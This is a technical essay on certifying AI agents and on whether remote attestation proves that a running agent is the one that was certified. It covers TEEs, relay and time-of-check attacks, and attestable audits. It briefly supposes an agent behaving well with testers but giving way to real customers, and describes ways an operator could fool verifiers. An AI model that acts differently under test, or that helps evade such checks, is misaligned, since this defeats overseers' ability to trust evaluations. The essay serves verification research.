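# Whether an Attested AI Agent Is the Agent That Was Certified

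## Certified unit, attestation and effective agent

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, for example to look up records, write messages or move money, and continues based on the results. Companies now let such agents deal with other companies' systems, and those companies would like to know what they are dealing with. An assessor can test the agent and issue a certificate, and the machine that runs the agent can supply an attestation, which is a signed report on the software the machine has loaded. However, "the agent" can refer to one thing in the certificate and another in the attestation, so the two documents together may not show that the running agent will behave as it did in the tests.

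In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe a certification system in which a counterparty could read claims about an agent's operation, behaviour or properties before interacting with it. Their examples include which tools the agent can reach, how capable it is with any modifications made after training, how much autonomy it has and how it handles sensitive information. The claims could come from a user, the company that deploys the agent or an outside auditor. The claims must be true, and whoever reads the certificate must also be able to check that "it corresponds to the agent with which they are interacting". They compare agent certificates with the ones that vouch for a website's domain ownership. This comparison makes agent certification look easier than it is, because a domain's owner is on record but an agent's conduct depends on how somebody has set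 it up that day.

Chan and colleagues' definition of an agent makes the demand even harder to meet. They define an agent instance as the model and its supporting software as set up for one particular user, with its own interaction history, tools and memory. Two instances of the same model can behave differently and may deserve different treatment. Their open research questions include how to verify that a certificate belongs to the instance at hand.

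### The refund agent

In an invented example, a shop runs an agent that handles complaints and issues refunds. An assessor tested the agent and certified that it pays out only on orders that qualify under the shop's returns policy, with errors in fewer than 1% of test conversations. A payment company carries out the refunds and accepts the agent's instructions only with a valid attestation. The shop has made some improvements since the test.

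| Part | In the assessor's test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Model | M1, with its safety filter | M1 with its safety filter, plus a cheaper model that receives some requests from a router |
| Instructions | A fixed system prompt | The same prompt |
| Tools | Order lookup; refunds up to $50 | The same two, plus email |
| Memory | None | Persistent across conversations |

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before any request, and a router is software that picks which model answers. The payment company receives a genuine and accurate attestation of M1 and the safety filter, but it still cannot tell whether the agent asking for a refund follows the returns policy. This is because customers can now send text to the model by email, a false claim from March can stay in memory until May, and the assessor never examined the cheaper model.

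### Certificates, attestations and declarations

A certificate is an assessor's statement that a described item met stated requirements under stated test conditions. The idea comes from conformity assessment, the practice of checking products against standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary, distinguishes assessment by the item's provider, by someone with a user's interest in the item (such as a purchaser), and by a third party who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Certification is the third party's job. The refund agent's assessor issues the certificate, and the payment company relies on it without having watched the tests.

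The certified unit is the exact item that the certificate describes. It may be a model, a component such as a safety filter, or a whole agent in one configuration. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, uses a coffee pot to show why the choice matters. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element does not provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety. Similarly, a certificate for M1 alone would cover only part of the refund agent. Schemes for ordinary software define the unit narrowly. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, a certificate for version 1.0 of a product does not apply to version 1.0.1 (CC Users Forum, *What happens when a certified product changes?*). Common Criteria (2004) also counts the same basic version in a new operating environment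 as a changed product.

Proposals for agent certificates can be less precise about the certified unit. *AgentDID* (2026) gives a sample credential in which an issuer signs an agent's benchmark results, including an overall score of 0.785 out of 1 on the AgentBench suite and separate scores such as 0.75 for tool use in a simulated web shop. The credential attaches the scores to an identifier. It includes a digest (a short cryptographic summary) of the test data, but no digest of the agent's own software. A relying party would learn the scores but would need another way to find out what was tested.

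An attestation is signed evidence, checkable by a third party, about what software is running or what someone has declared. Conformity assessment uses the word differently, which can cause confusion. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the ISO/IEC definition, in which attestation means issuing a statement, very nearly a certificate, that an item has demonstrably fulfilled the requirements. The computing sense appears in the reference architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. A machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence against the values it expects, and a relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to allow. For the refund agent, the shop's server produces the evidence and the payment company relies on the result. The payment company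 can verify the evidence itself or use a service it trusts.

Some agent proposals use "attestation" in both senses. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) uses it for cryptographic proof of an agent's integrity, its source, how it operates or its compliance with particular policies. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) let an attestation cover anything from a model version to bounds on the agent's capabilities. Under definitions this broad, a valid attestation could be a signed digest of M1's weights or a signed promise to follow the returns policy, so a relying party learns little from its validity until it checks which claim was signed.

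An identity credential establishes who is acting and with what delegated authority. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates this from any claim about how reliably the agent works. The distinction matters because, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes, an agent can present a valid identifier and a correctly issued credential while running a compromised model.

Declared behaviour is what the agent's developer or operator says it will and will not do. The shop might publish a page stating that its agent never refunds more than $50 and keeps no record of conversations. Customers and counterparties rely on such declarations, and an assessor may use them as the requirements to test against. Some declarations are called certificates. *A2AS* (2025) proposes "behavior certificates" that list an agent's permissions, such as read-only access to certain files, and that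 software can enforce while the agent runs. Developers may distribute these certificates, or an organisation may sign its own after inspection. Enforcement is useful, but as evidence, a self-signed list of permissions is still a declaration, because no independent assessor has tested anything.

### Harness and effective agent

None of these documents has to describe the system that acts. A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that builds its context, runs its tool calls and determines when it stops. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires an agent harness to do four things at runtime: run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; give the model an interface to tools; manage what enters and leaves the model's context; and apply at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The refund agent's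 $50 cap is such a control if ordinary code enforces it, but not if it is only a sentence in the prompt.

Researchers use "harness" in different ways. Reid and colleagues use it only for the control loop and call the added tools and memory a "scaffold", a word that others use as a synonym for "harness". *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness as everything except the model, including the rules that decide which model handles which subtask. The broader definition suits the refund agent because its router is outside M1 and determines how often M1 answers.

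The effective agent is everything that together produces the actions in use: model, instructions, tools, memory, harness, permissions and environment. Zhu and Cai (2026) describe a closely related idea in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. They argue that any reported result belongs to a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the operating environment and U the user or institution that delegates authority to the system. Their harness includes prompts, memory, tool descriptions and credential handling. They point out that changing the commands available to the model can change outcomes even if its weights stay the same. The payment company deals with the effective agent whether or not any document describes it.

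### Three senses of "match"

To ask whether the running agent "matches" the certified one is to ask one of three questions, and the answers can differ.

The agents may share the same artefact, meaning that some component, usually the model's weights or a program file, is bit-for-bit identical to the one the assessor tested. Comparing digests is enough to check this.

They may share a configuration, meaning the same list of parts with the same instructions, settings and permissions. *VET Your Agent* (2025) identifies a configuration with an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's core and each of its tools, along with a means of verifying each entry. A digest of the whole document serves as the agent's identifier. If the shop added its email tool to such a document, the refund agent would get a new identifier.

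The two agents may instead show the same behaviour within a stated tolerance. For example, let p be the share of conversations in which the refund agent pays out wrongly. The agents match if p in use exceeds p in the test by no more than a margin ε, over a stated range of conversations and a stated period. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines a similar formal test, a "coherence policy" that takes an agent's registered configuration and its observed behaviour within a time window and returns true or false. Without a stated margin and period, the question of whether the agents match has no definite answer, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input.

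The refund agent has the same artefact as the certified agent but a different configuration. M1 is unchanged, but it now has an inbox and a memory. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) accept that two deployments of the same weights have the same identity at the level of the model, even if they behave differently. The reverse can happen when an agent calls its model by name over the internet, because the provider can put different weights behind the name while every setting stays the same.

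An agent's artefact and its behaviour can also change independently. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, held the search results fixed and varied only what the agent had in memory about its user. Although the models were unchanged, a memory that expressed a preference for one publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three cited sources. Conversely, if the shop compressed M1's weights to save money, every digest would change but the rate of wrong payouts might not.

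An agent's behaviour can change even when its configuration stays the same. Suppose the assessor tested the agent with scripted customers who made honest mistakes, and in December a fraud ring starts sending it forged delivery notices. The error rate could climb from under 1% to 4% with no part or setting altered. Conversely, rewording a greeting in the system prompt creates a new configuration but leaves payouts unchanged.

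An attestation is mostly evidence about artefacts, though it can cover some of the configuration if the operator has arranged for it. A certificate like the shop's records how one configuration behaved under test. The payment company cares about how the agent behaves in use, and it needs further argument to draw a conclusion about that from a signed report.

### From a valid attestation to the certified property

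The argument requires six premises beyond the fact that the attestation verifies. Each appears below, with what could go wrong for the refund agent if only that premise were missing.

1. The report is genuine and fresh, and it comes from the party with which the payment company is dealing. Otherwise the shop could pass on a report from someone else's server, which does run M1, while its own server runs something else.

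2. The identifier in the report refers to the item that the assessor tested, and the certificate concerns the property at issue. Otherwise the digest could belong to a later build of M1, or the certificate could be about offensive language and have nothing to do with refunds.

3. The report covers every part that shapes behaviour. Otherwise the email tool, the memory and the router can steer payouts from outside it.

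4. The property that the assessor found in the certified unit also holds for the agent assembled from the reported parts. Otherwise M1 could apply the returns policy perfectly to written test questions and misapply it when it has to read a real order record.

5. Nothing relevant has changed since the test and the report. Otherwise the shop could raise the refund cap to $500 an hour after its server signed.

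6. Conduct under test predicts conduct in use. Otherwise the agent could turn down the assessor's scripted customers and give way to real ones who argue for longer.

Therefore the effective agent has the certified property.

The six premises together imply the conclusion. The report describes the party being dealt with (1) and includes the item that passed the test (2). It leaves out nothing that matters (3), so an agent assembled from the reported parts is the effective agent at the moment of signing. That assembly has the property under test conditions (4), is still the same assembly (5), and behaves in use as it does under test (6). Premise 4 has to be about the reported parts. If it were directly about the effective agent, it would already contain most of the conclusion, and the argument would not need the attestation.

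If a premise fails, the conclusion loses its support but may still be true. The refund agent in the example fails on coverage and change. It may still refund exactly the right orders, but the payment company can't learn that from the attestation.

How much each premise has to establish depends on the certified unit. If the assessor certified the whole agent, there is little further assembly that could change its behavior, but the attestation report has to cover the prompt, tools, memory and router to show that the same agent is running. If the assessor certified only M1, one digest identifies the unit, and nearly all the doubt is about whether M1 still behaves well inside the refund agent.

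The argument also assumes that the certificate is true. Chan and colleagues recall TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. They cite evidence from Edelman (2009) that sites with its certification were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. They also warn that certificates could create a false sense of security where nobody yet knows how to guarantee the certified property. For example, they say it may not be feasible to give a useful bound on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint.

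Even with an honest assessor and a modest claim, small doubts about each of the six premises add up. A payment company that is 95% sure of each one, and thinks they fail independently, should be about 74% sure that all six hold. If it doesn't know how the failures are related, it can conclude only that the probability is at least 70%.

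## What a valid attestation proves

The first of the six premises is that the report is genuine, fresh, and from the party the payment company is dealing with. Cryptography can do more to establish this premise than the other five. But a signature alone shows only that the report is genuine. Proving that it is fresh and comes from that party depends on what the machine signs along with the digest, and protocol designers still disagree about how to do this securely.

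### How remote attestation works

Suppose the shop runs M1 and its safety filter in a trusted execution environment (TEE). This is a region of a computer that the hardware, or the software managing its virtual machines, isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, finds the same pattern of measurement and comparison across the main kinds of TEE. With a check for freshness added, it goes as follows:

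1. The platform loads the software into the TEE and records a cryptographic digest of it. This digest is the measurement, and changing a single bit of the software would change it.
2. The payment company sends a nonce, which is a random number that it has not used before.
3. The platform signs a report that contains the measurement and the nonce. It uses an attestation key tied to the processor, which ordinary software on the machine cannot read.
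4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the chip vendor's root certificate.
5. The verifier compares the nonce with the one sent in step 2. It also compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement it expects if the right software is running.

The report is R = Sign_AK(m, n), where AK is the attestation key, m is the measurement and n is the nonce. The verifier accepts R if the signature and its certificates are valid, n is the nonce the verifier sent, and m equals the reference value m*.

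Besides the attester, verifier and relying party, the RATS architecture by Birkholz and colleagues has an endorser and a reference value provider, which give the verifier what it needs for steps 4 and 5.

| Role | Task | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The shop's server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to sign and measure correctly | The chip vendor |
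| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The developer of the software that serves M1 |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | A checking service, or the payment company itself |
| Relying party | Decides what to allow, given the result | The payment company |

One organisation can take several roles, and some combinations weaken the evidence. If the shop supplies its own reference values, a match shows only that the shop is running whatever it registered. Imamura notes that when the software is open source and its build is reproducible, a verifier can avoid this dependence by building the software and computing the reference value itself. A published binary also lets the verifier compute the value. With proprietary software, the verifier has to accept the provider's reference value, and it cannot tell from a digest what the software does.

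What "valid" means also depends on the verifier's policy. Birkholz and colleagues allow a policy to accept any member of a set of reference values, so a valid result could mean that the server runs one of the last twenty builds. A payment company that cares about a particular build needs to know which measurement matched.

The result can reach the payment company in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the shop's server sends its evidence to the payment company, which forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the server gets a signed result from the verifier in advance and can show it to many companies until it expires. The passport model takes less work and can be used even when the verifier is offline, but the payment company may get a result from the day before.

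### Load time, signing time and time of use

Even a report signed a second ago can contain an old measurement. Intel's SGX measures the program image when loading it. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect whole virtual machines, measure the virtual machine's initial memory at launch. If the shop launched its server in November and the payment company asks for a report in December, the December signature covers a measurement taken in November. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, a matching nonce shows only that the machine signed after the verifier chose the nonce, so the signed values may be much older.

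Run-time measurement covers some of what happens after launch. Imamura describes the Linux Integrity Measurement Architecture, which logs a digest of each file that programs access, according to a policy. The log would be easy to edit, so the system also uses each new digest d to update the value r of a protected register, roughly by the rule r_new = H(r_old ∥ d), where H is a hash function and ∥ joins two strings. The verifier recomputes this value from the log and compares it with the register's. If the shop deleted the entry for a script it wanted to hide, the two values would no longer agree. However, the log covers only the files that the policy selects, and it records digests of their contents on disk, not what a program later does with them in memory.

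Whatever the platform measures, something can change between the check and the use. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, illustrate this "time of check, time of use" problem with sensors that meter a city's electricity. Malware could falsify the readings all day and restore the original software just before the daily attestation. Every report would be genuine and every measurement correct. Their remedy is a small hardware component that records when the device's program memory last changed and includes that time in the attested data. The verifier then learns how long the software has been unchanged, which is much more useful than knowing only its current state. They designed the component for microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, so the shop could not simply switch it on for a server running a language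 model.

A valid attestation gives less assurance about larger systems. In *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) want relying parties to be able to check that any change to an attester's configuration follows an agreed policy, but they know of no current system that guarantees this. Frequent attestation reduces the time a bad change could go unnoticed but does not eliminate it. Their draft therefore asks for new evidence over an existing connection just before a high-impact action, such as an AI agent initiating a payment.

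Suppose the payment company sends the refund agent's server a nonce at 12:00:00, receives the report at 12:00:01, and keeps the connection open until a refund request arrives at 12:20. The platform signed the report within that one second, so the company has no attested information about the following twenty minutes. If the company asks for a new report before each refund, the gap between report and refund shrinks to perhaps a second. It cannot reach zero, because the server's state could change immediately after the signature.

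Besides nonces, Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to establish freshness, signed timestamps and identifiers that a central service broadcasts at intervals. Timestamps need a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack, and an attacker who can delay the broadcasts can pass off old evidence as current. A nonce requires an extra exchange of messages, which seems a minor drawback just before a payment.

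### Tying the report to the connection

A nonce stops someone from reusing an old report (a replay), but not from passing along a new report from a different machine (a relay).

Suppose the shop's server runs a cheap substitute for M1, while a machine it rents runs M1 in a TEE. The payment company sends its nonce to the shop, which forwards it to the rented machine. The rented machine returns a genuine report with the right measurement and nonce, and the shop sends that report to the payment company. All five steps of the procedure succeed, but the refund requests still come from the substitute.

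The usual remedy is to put the connection's key in the report. Companies' servers normally communicate over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, in which a party authenticates itself by proving that it holds the private key for its certificate. If the TEE generates that key pair and keeps the private half inside, the report can include a digest of the public half, k:

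R = Sign_AK(m, n, H(k))

The payment company checks that k is the key at the other end of its connection. A relayed report would contain the rented machine's key, and the shop's server could not prove that it holds that key. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) took this approach early and placed the attestation data in the TLS certificate, so existing TLS software needed few changes. Mihalcea and colleagues consider binding the report to the connection paramount for every use they list. They cite the vulnerability CVE-2026-33697 as an example of what attackers can exploit without this binding.

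The details are still in dispute. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing both the nonce and the key digest with a single value, the attestation binder. Each side computes it from a hash of the connection's two opening messages and a hash of the attester's public key. Both sides contribute random numbers to the opening messages, so neither can force the binder to repeat an earlier value.

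The binder contains nothing secret, and this is the weak point. If the TLS software runs outside the TEE, a dishonest host can complete the handshake with its own key, compute the matching binder and ask a TEE to sign it. Sheffer and colleagues require the TEE to refuse to sign unless the binder matches a key it holds. They acknowledge that some TEEs accept any value without this check, so they propose adding a thin layer of software to perform it. A critical draft (2026) submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, argues that the binder does not prevent relays, because it includes no secret shared by the two ends. The working group is still seeking agreement. The IETF's *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) sorts the designs by when attestation takes place and records participants' opinions on each.

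A relay can also exploit designs that split the attester, so that an application receives the verifier's request and a separate service, possibly on another machine, produces the evidence. *PRA-TLS* (2026) prevents this by having the service's TEE encrypt the nonce with a key that only TEEs on the same machine can derive. If an attacker sends the request to a different machine, the application's TEE cannot decrypt the nonce correctly and rejects the evidence.

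How long the bound key stays in use matters too. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who intercept a client's requests to a genuine service, read them and pass them on so that the answers look normal. In several existing designs, the TEE attests to the same long-lived key that identifies the service. An attacker who copies that key can impersonate the service from an ordinary computer. The attacker can even pass a check that uses a new nonce by forwarding the nonce to the real TEE, which will attest to the same key.

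Gu and colleagues instead have the TEE attest to the temporary key material that TLS creates for each connection, so a stolen certificate key is not enough to pass the check. Their system, TLSLatch, also holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. They focus on protecting clients' secrets, but TLSLatch can attest both ends of a connection, so a payment company could use it to check an agent that connects to it. The company should finish the check before it moves any money. TLSLatch also has a batch mode that confirms many connections together with less overhead, but the refunds may already have gone out by the time the confirmation arrives.

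Binding the report to the connection does not show who runs the TEE. Anyone who can obtain the software can rent suitable hardware and produce a valid report from it. Gu and colleagues show that an attack can succeed if the attacker has the service's credentials, has a TEE that meets the client's policy, and can read what reaches that TEE. Mihalcea and colleagues therefore want attestation to complement ordinary authentication, not replace it. The payment company needs the shop's certificate to know that it is dealing with the shop, and the attestation to know what software holds the key.

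### Proofs about static code

A zero-knowledge proof, another kind of evidence about software, lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) ran a C compiler inside a system that produces such proofs. The output was a compiled program and a proof that the claimed compiler had produced it from the claimed source code. They tested the system on 200 synthetic programs and 52 source files from two widely used cryptographic libraries. The system blocked all their attempts to cheat, including tampering with the source and substituting the compiler.

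This is strong evidence about where a file came from, but the proof would be just as valid if nobody ever ran the file. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) calls this the deployment integrity gap. Its framework proves properties of a bundle of model files identified by a digest. A dishonest company could keep presenting proofs about the audited bundle while serving customers with a different one. The paper recommends using two methods together, a zero-knowledge proof to establish a property of the bundle and run-time attestation to establish that this bundle is in service.

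A hardware-signed report does not always describe a live service, either. Imamura uses TEEs to build and audit software, and the TEEs sign reports on the finished work. These reports deliberately contain no nonce, because the developer will reuse them for every later deployment. The verifier still has to attest the running machine separately. If the shop sent the payment company only an audit report of this kind, the signature would be valid, but the company would learn nothing about the server it was connected to.

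Zero-knowledge proofs can also verify a program's execution. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes computational integrity as assurance that a given output came from running a given program on a given input. If the shop attached such a proof to every refund, the payment company could confirm that M1 had produced each refund decision from the corresponding conversation, whatever else the server was running. Each proof would cover only that decision and would not show what handled the next request.

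The main obstacle to full zero-knowledge proofs is the computation they require. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, they are several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary use of a model. In their tests, one proof took nearly eight seconds for image classifiers with at most 3.5 million parameters, and language models commonly have billions. The proof also applies to a version of the model with rounded numbers, and the rounding can introduce relative errors of up to 0.1%. A TEE runs the software more or less as it is, with much less computation, but the payment company has to trust the hardware.

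### What follows, and what it rests on

If every check succeeds, including the check on the connection's key, the payment company can conclude that a platform with a key certified by the chip vendor loaded software with digest m into a TEE. It can also conclude that the TEE was running when the platform signed the report, that the platform signed it after the company sent its nonce, and that the TEE holds the private key for this connection. It cannot conclude that the software has any particular property, or that prompts, tools and remote models outside the measurement are the ones the assessor tested.

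Even this conclusion depends on trusting the hardware vendor to design the isolation correctly, keep attestation keys secret during manufacture and certify only genuine chips. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can forge evidence if key protection fails anywhere in this process. Researchers have also published practical physical attacks on this kind of hardware, so a valid signature is weaker evidence when someone with physical access to the machine has a motive to forge it.

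The shop may have both the motive and the access, if the server is in its back office. The payment company would have better evidence if the server were in the data centre of a cloud provider with no stake in the refunds. However, Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that standard attestation does not show which organisation manages a machine. Sakurai proposes that the organisation issue a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The verifier then compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. In tests on Intel hardware, this added about five milliseconds to verification. It moves some of the trust to the organisation, which has to guard its machines and revoke the certificates of any it sells.

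The payment company also has to trust the software that does the verifying. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts the verifier as part of the trusted computing base, the code that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. If a programmer forgets to make the verifier compare the key in the report with the key on the connection, the relay works again and nothing looks wrong. An attacker who can edit the list of reference values can make the verifier accept different software without forging a report.

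Finally, the measured code must not leak the connection's key or use it on behalf of a program outside the TEE. Otherwise the shop's substitute model could write the refund requests and have the attested program send them. Code is easier to check for such flaws when it is short. Xie and colleagues built an attested relay that carries traffic between agents and model providers, with a trusted path of 851 lines that anyone can rebuild to reproduce the measurement. When they planted ten violations of the relay's security rules in the code, one commercial coding agent found eight and another found all ten. A server that runs a language model needs far more code than a relay, so an auditor would have much more to read before trusting its digest.

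## From a software identifier to a certified property

A successful attestation shows the payment company that software with digest m holds the connection's key. The second premise has to connect m to the claim that the agent pays refunds only on qualifying orders. For that, m must be the digest of the item the assessor tested, and the test must have been about refunds. Engineers now have good ways to match a digest to a tested item, at least for ordinary code. It is much harder to judge how strongly passing a particular test supports the claim, and cryptography can't settle that.

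### Properties instead of configurations

Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) pointed out in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that a relying party wants to know how a program behaves, but attestation certifies only which binary is running. To infer the behaviour from the binary, the relying party has to trust the vendor, and a program that passes attestation can still have bugs or act maliciously. The paper also identifies a practical problem with lists of approved software. If a program has ten patches and users can apply any subset of them, somebody has to decide which of the 1,024 combinations are acceptable.

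Sadeghi and Stüble (2004), in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, came to a similar view from a worry about markets. No verifier can examine every configuration, so verifiers would approve a few mainstream ones, and people who ran Linux could find themselves shut out however safe their machines were. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that a platform should instead attest to a property P, such as strict separation between its processes, whatever software provides it. A trusted third party examines a configuration S₀ and signs a property certificate,

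cert(sk_TTP, S₀, P),

where sk_TTP is the third party's signing key. The verifier needs a fresh, valid attestation from the platform and a valid certificate from the third party. It also needs the same configuration to appear in both, and the certified property to be the one it asked for. A zero-knowledge proof can establish all this without revealing S₀, so the verifier has no way to discriminate against particular software.

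This is the link that premise 2 requires. For the refund agent, S₀ would be the digest of the shop's software and P would be "refunds follow the returns policy". The hard part is finding out whether S₀ has P, which Sadeghi and Stüble left outside the scope of their paper and thought difficult, if not impossible, in practice. They suggested that the parties could agree on standard "property profiles", modelled on those in Common Criteria, for third parties to use in their evaluations. Chen, Landfermann and colleagues (2006), in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, turned the idea into a concrete protocol. Imamura points out, however, that a third party's credential proves that the third party signed it but doesn't prove that the third party inspected anything.

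Haldar and colleagues moved the inspection onto the attested machine. Their trusted virtual machine runs programs in a portable format, such as Java's, and can examine them before and while they run. The relying party writes the check and sends it to the machine. In one prototype, a server in a file-sharing network sent each client a small "protocol watcher" that read the client's outgoing messages. It checked that the client gave its own network address and that any file the client offered existed, because attackers could use false answers to direct a flood of traffic at a victim. The checks caused no measurable delay. With or without them, 5,000 exchanges took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds.

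A short program can answer both of those questions by checking a message and a disk, but it cannot as easily decide whether a customer deserves a refund. Haldar and colleagues acknowledged that, even for ordinary software, few existing analyses dealt with the properties relevant to a remote server.

### Two certificates and a running measurement

Imamura's design replaces the trusted third party with audit software that runs in a TEE. It assumes that the shop wants to keep its source code secret and that the payment company doesn't trust the shop, which might present forged, outdated or mismatched certificates.

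The design first has to connect source code to the program that runs. Auditors usually examine source code because people can read it, but attestation measures the compiled program, which may not match that source. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders on the company's build server inserted malicious code into its software updates and left the source repository clean. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by compiling inside a TEE. The TEE records a digest of the source before the build begins and runs the build in a sandbox, so that a hostile build script cannot tamper with the record. It then signs the source digest together with the digest of the result. The system added 42 seconds of start-up time and made builds about 14% longer. It compiled projects as complex as Clang without changes to the source.

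An older method, the reproducible build, needs no special hardware. Independent parties repeat the build and check that they get identical bits. But this takes a lot of work, and the Debian project needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. Outsiders also can't rebuild code they aren't allowed to see. Ron and Monperrus's zero-knowledge compilation is another option for small programs.

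Let S be the shop's source code, Conf_Bld the build configuration, and B the resulting program, with measurement m_B. The attestable builder certifies

d_Bld = (H(S), H(Conf_Bld), m_B).

A separate attestable auditor takes the same source and build configuration, runs the audit and certifies

d_Aud = (H(S), H(Conf_Bld), H(Aux), Conf_Aud, Verdict).

Conf_Aud contains the audit's public settings, such as a set of rules or a time limit. Aux is any private extra input, such as a formal proof. Each TEE puts a digest of its list into a hardware-signed report. The payment company gets m from the shop's running server in the usual way and then cross-checks everything.

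| Check | Example of what it catches |
|---|---|
| Both reports have valid hardware signatures | A certificate that the shop made up |
| The builder's and auditor's measurements match their public releases | A doctored auditor that approves everything |
| The digest in each report matches its list | A verdict that the shop edited afterwards |
| H(S) is the same in both lists | An audit of a cleaner version of the source |
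| H(Conf_Bld) is the same in both lists | An audit with the refund cap compiled in, and a build without it |
| m_B equals m | A server that runs some other program |

If every check succeeds, the running program has measurement m_B, the builder made that program from source with digest H(S), and the audit of that source produced Verdict. The payment company learns this without seeing the source or the program.

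The builder and auditor must themselves be public so that the payment company can compute their reference values independently. Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing Proofs*, require the same of any TEE program that proves something about private data, because the verifier never sees the details of the run and must make sure that the program tests the property correctly in every case. Hugenroth and colleagues recommended making the first trusted builder image reproducible but left this to future work. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, have since done it for their own build system, where a verifier can rebuild the whole image from public source. They note that the result proves where a program came from and "not software intent".

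The audit certificate includes H(Aux), the digest of the auxiliary input, but this appears only in d_Aud, so the verifier has nothing to compare it with. The cross-checks therefore cannot catch an audit that used a different auxiliary input, although Imamura argues that they do. This is harmless if Aux is a formal proof, because any proof the checker accepts will do. It would matter if the shop supplied the test conversations as Aux, because the payment company would see only their digest and could not tell whether they were easy.

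The auditor's machine, like the shop's server, is safer when a neutral party hosts it. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys by tapping a server's memory bus with equipment costing less than $1,000. A shop that stole a key this way could sign any verdict it liked.

Imamura has so far implemented only part of the design. The prototype runs Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security problems, inside an Intel SGX enclave and produces a valid audit certificate, but it does not include the builder or the verifier's cross-checks. The individual steps are fairly conventional, though, and I see no obvious reason why the rest would not work.

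### A score attached to each reply

Language models don't fit the build step, because nobody compiles a model's weights from source code. Imamura instead lets S be the weight file itself and leaves out the builder. An open-source server, which the verifier can inspect, loads the weights and includes their digest in its attestation. The audit is a benchmark run, and Verdict is the score.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, had already built a system of this kind. They address a problem that Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list as open: how to make an audit verifiable. The model's provider wants to keep the weights secret. The auditor wants to keep the test secret, because a provider who knew the questions could prepare the model for them. Both parties send their material in encrypted form to a TEE that neither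 controls, and the procedure continues as follows:

1. The TEE decrypts the model M, the test code C and the dataset D, and runs the test in a sandbox.
2. It publishes the score R to a public log, with an attestation that binds H(M) and the digest of C and D to R.
3. Later, a second TEE starts up to serve the model. It downloads the audit attestation from the log and includes it in its own attestation.
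4. The provider loads the model into this second TEE, which shuts down if the model's digest differs from the one on record.
5. A user sends a prompt p and gets back the reply x with a signed statement that covers H(M), p, x and R.

With such a system, each of M1's refund decisions could come with evidence that the audited model produced it, along with that model's score. The payment company could keep the evidence in case of a dispute. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could similarly prove in court, after an accident, that the audited model was driving at the time.

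Schnabl and colleagues write that the audit attestation binds the score, but their pseudocode signs only the digests of the model and the test, and publishes the score, R, separately. Implementers should avoid this slip, because it would let an attacker who can alter the published score attach a false one to a genuine attestation.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) binds the model, the inputs and a fixed system prompt to each output. Including the system prompt would help the payment company, because the same weights can follow the returns policy under one set of instructions and ignore it under another. A score for the weights alone doesn't show which instructions the shop is using.

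Schnabl and colleagues tested their system with the eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU and limited memory, so they quantised the model, storing each weight in four bits. For comparison, they ran the same model with 16-bit weights on an ordinary GPU without an enclave. They used 500 prompts from each benchmark.

| | Enclave, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
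|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
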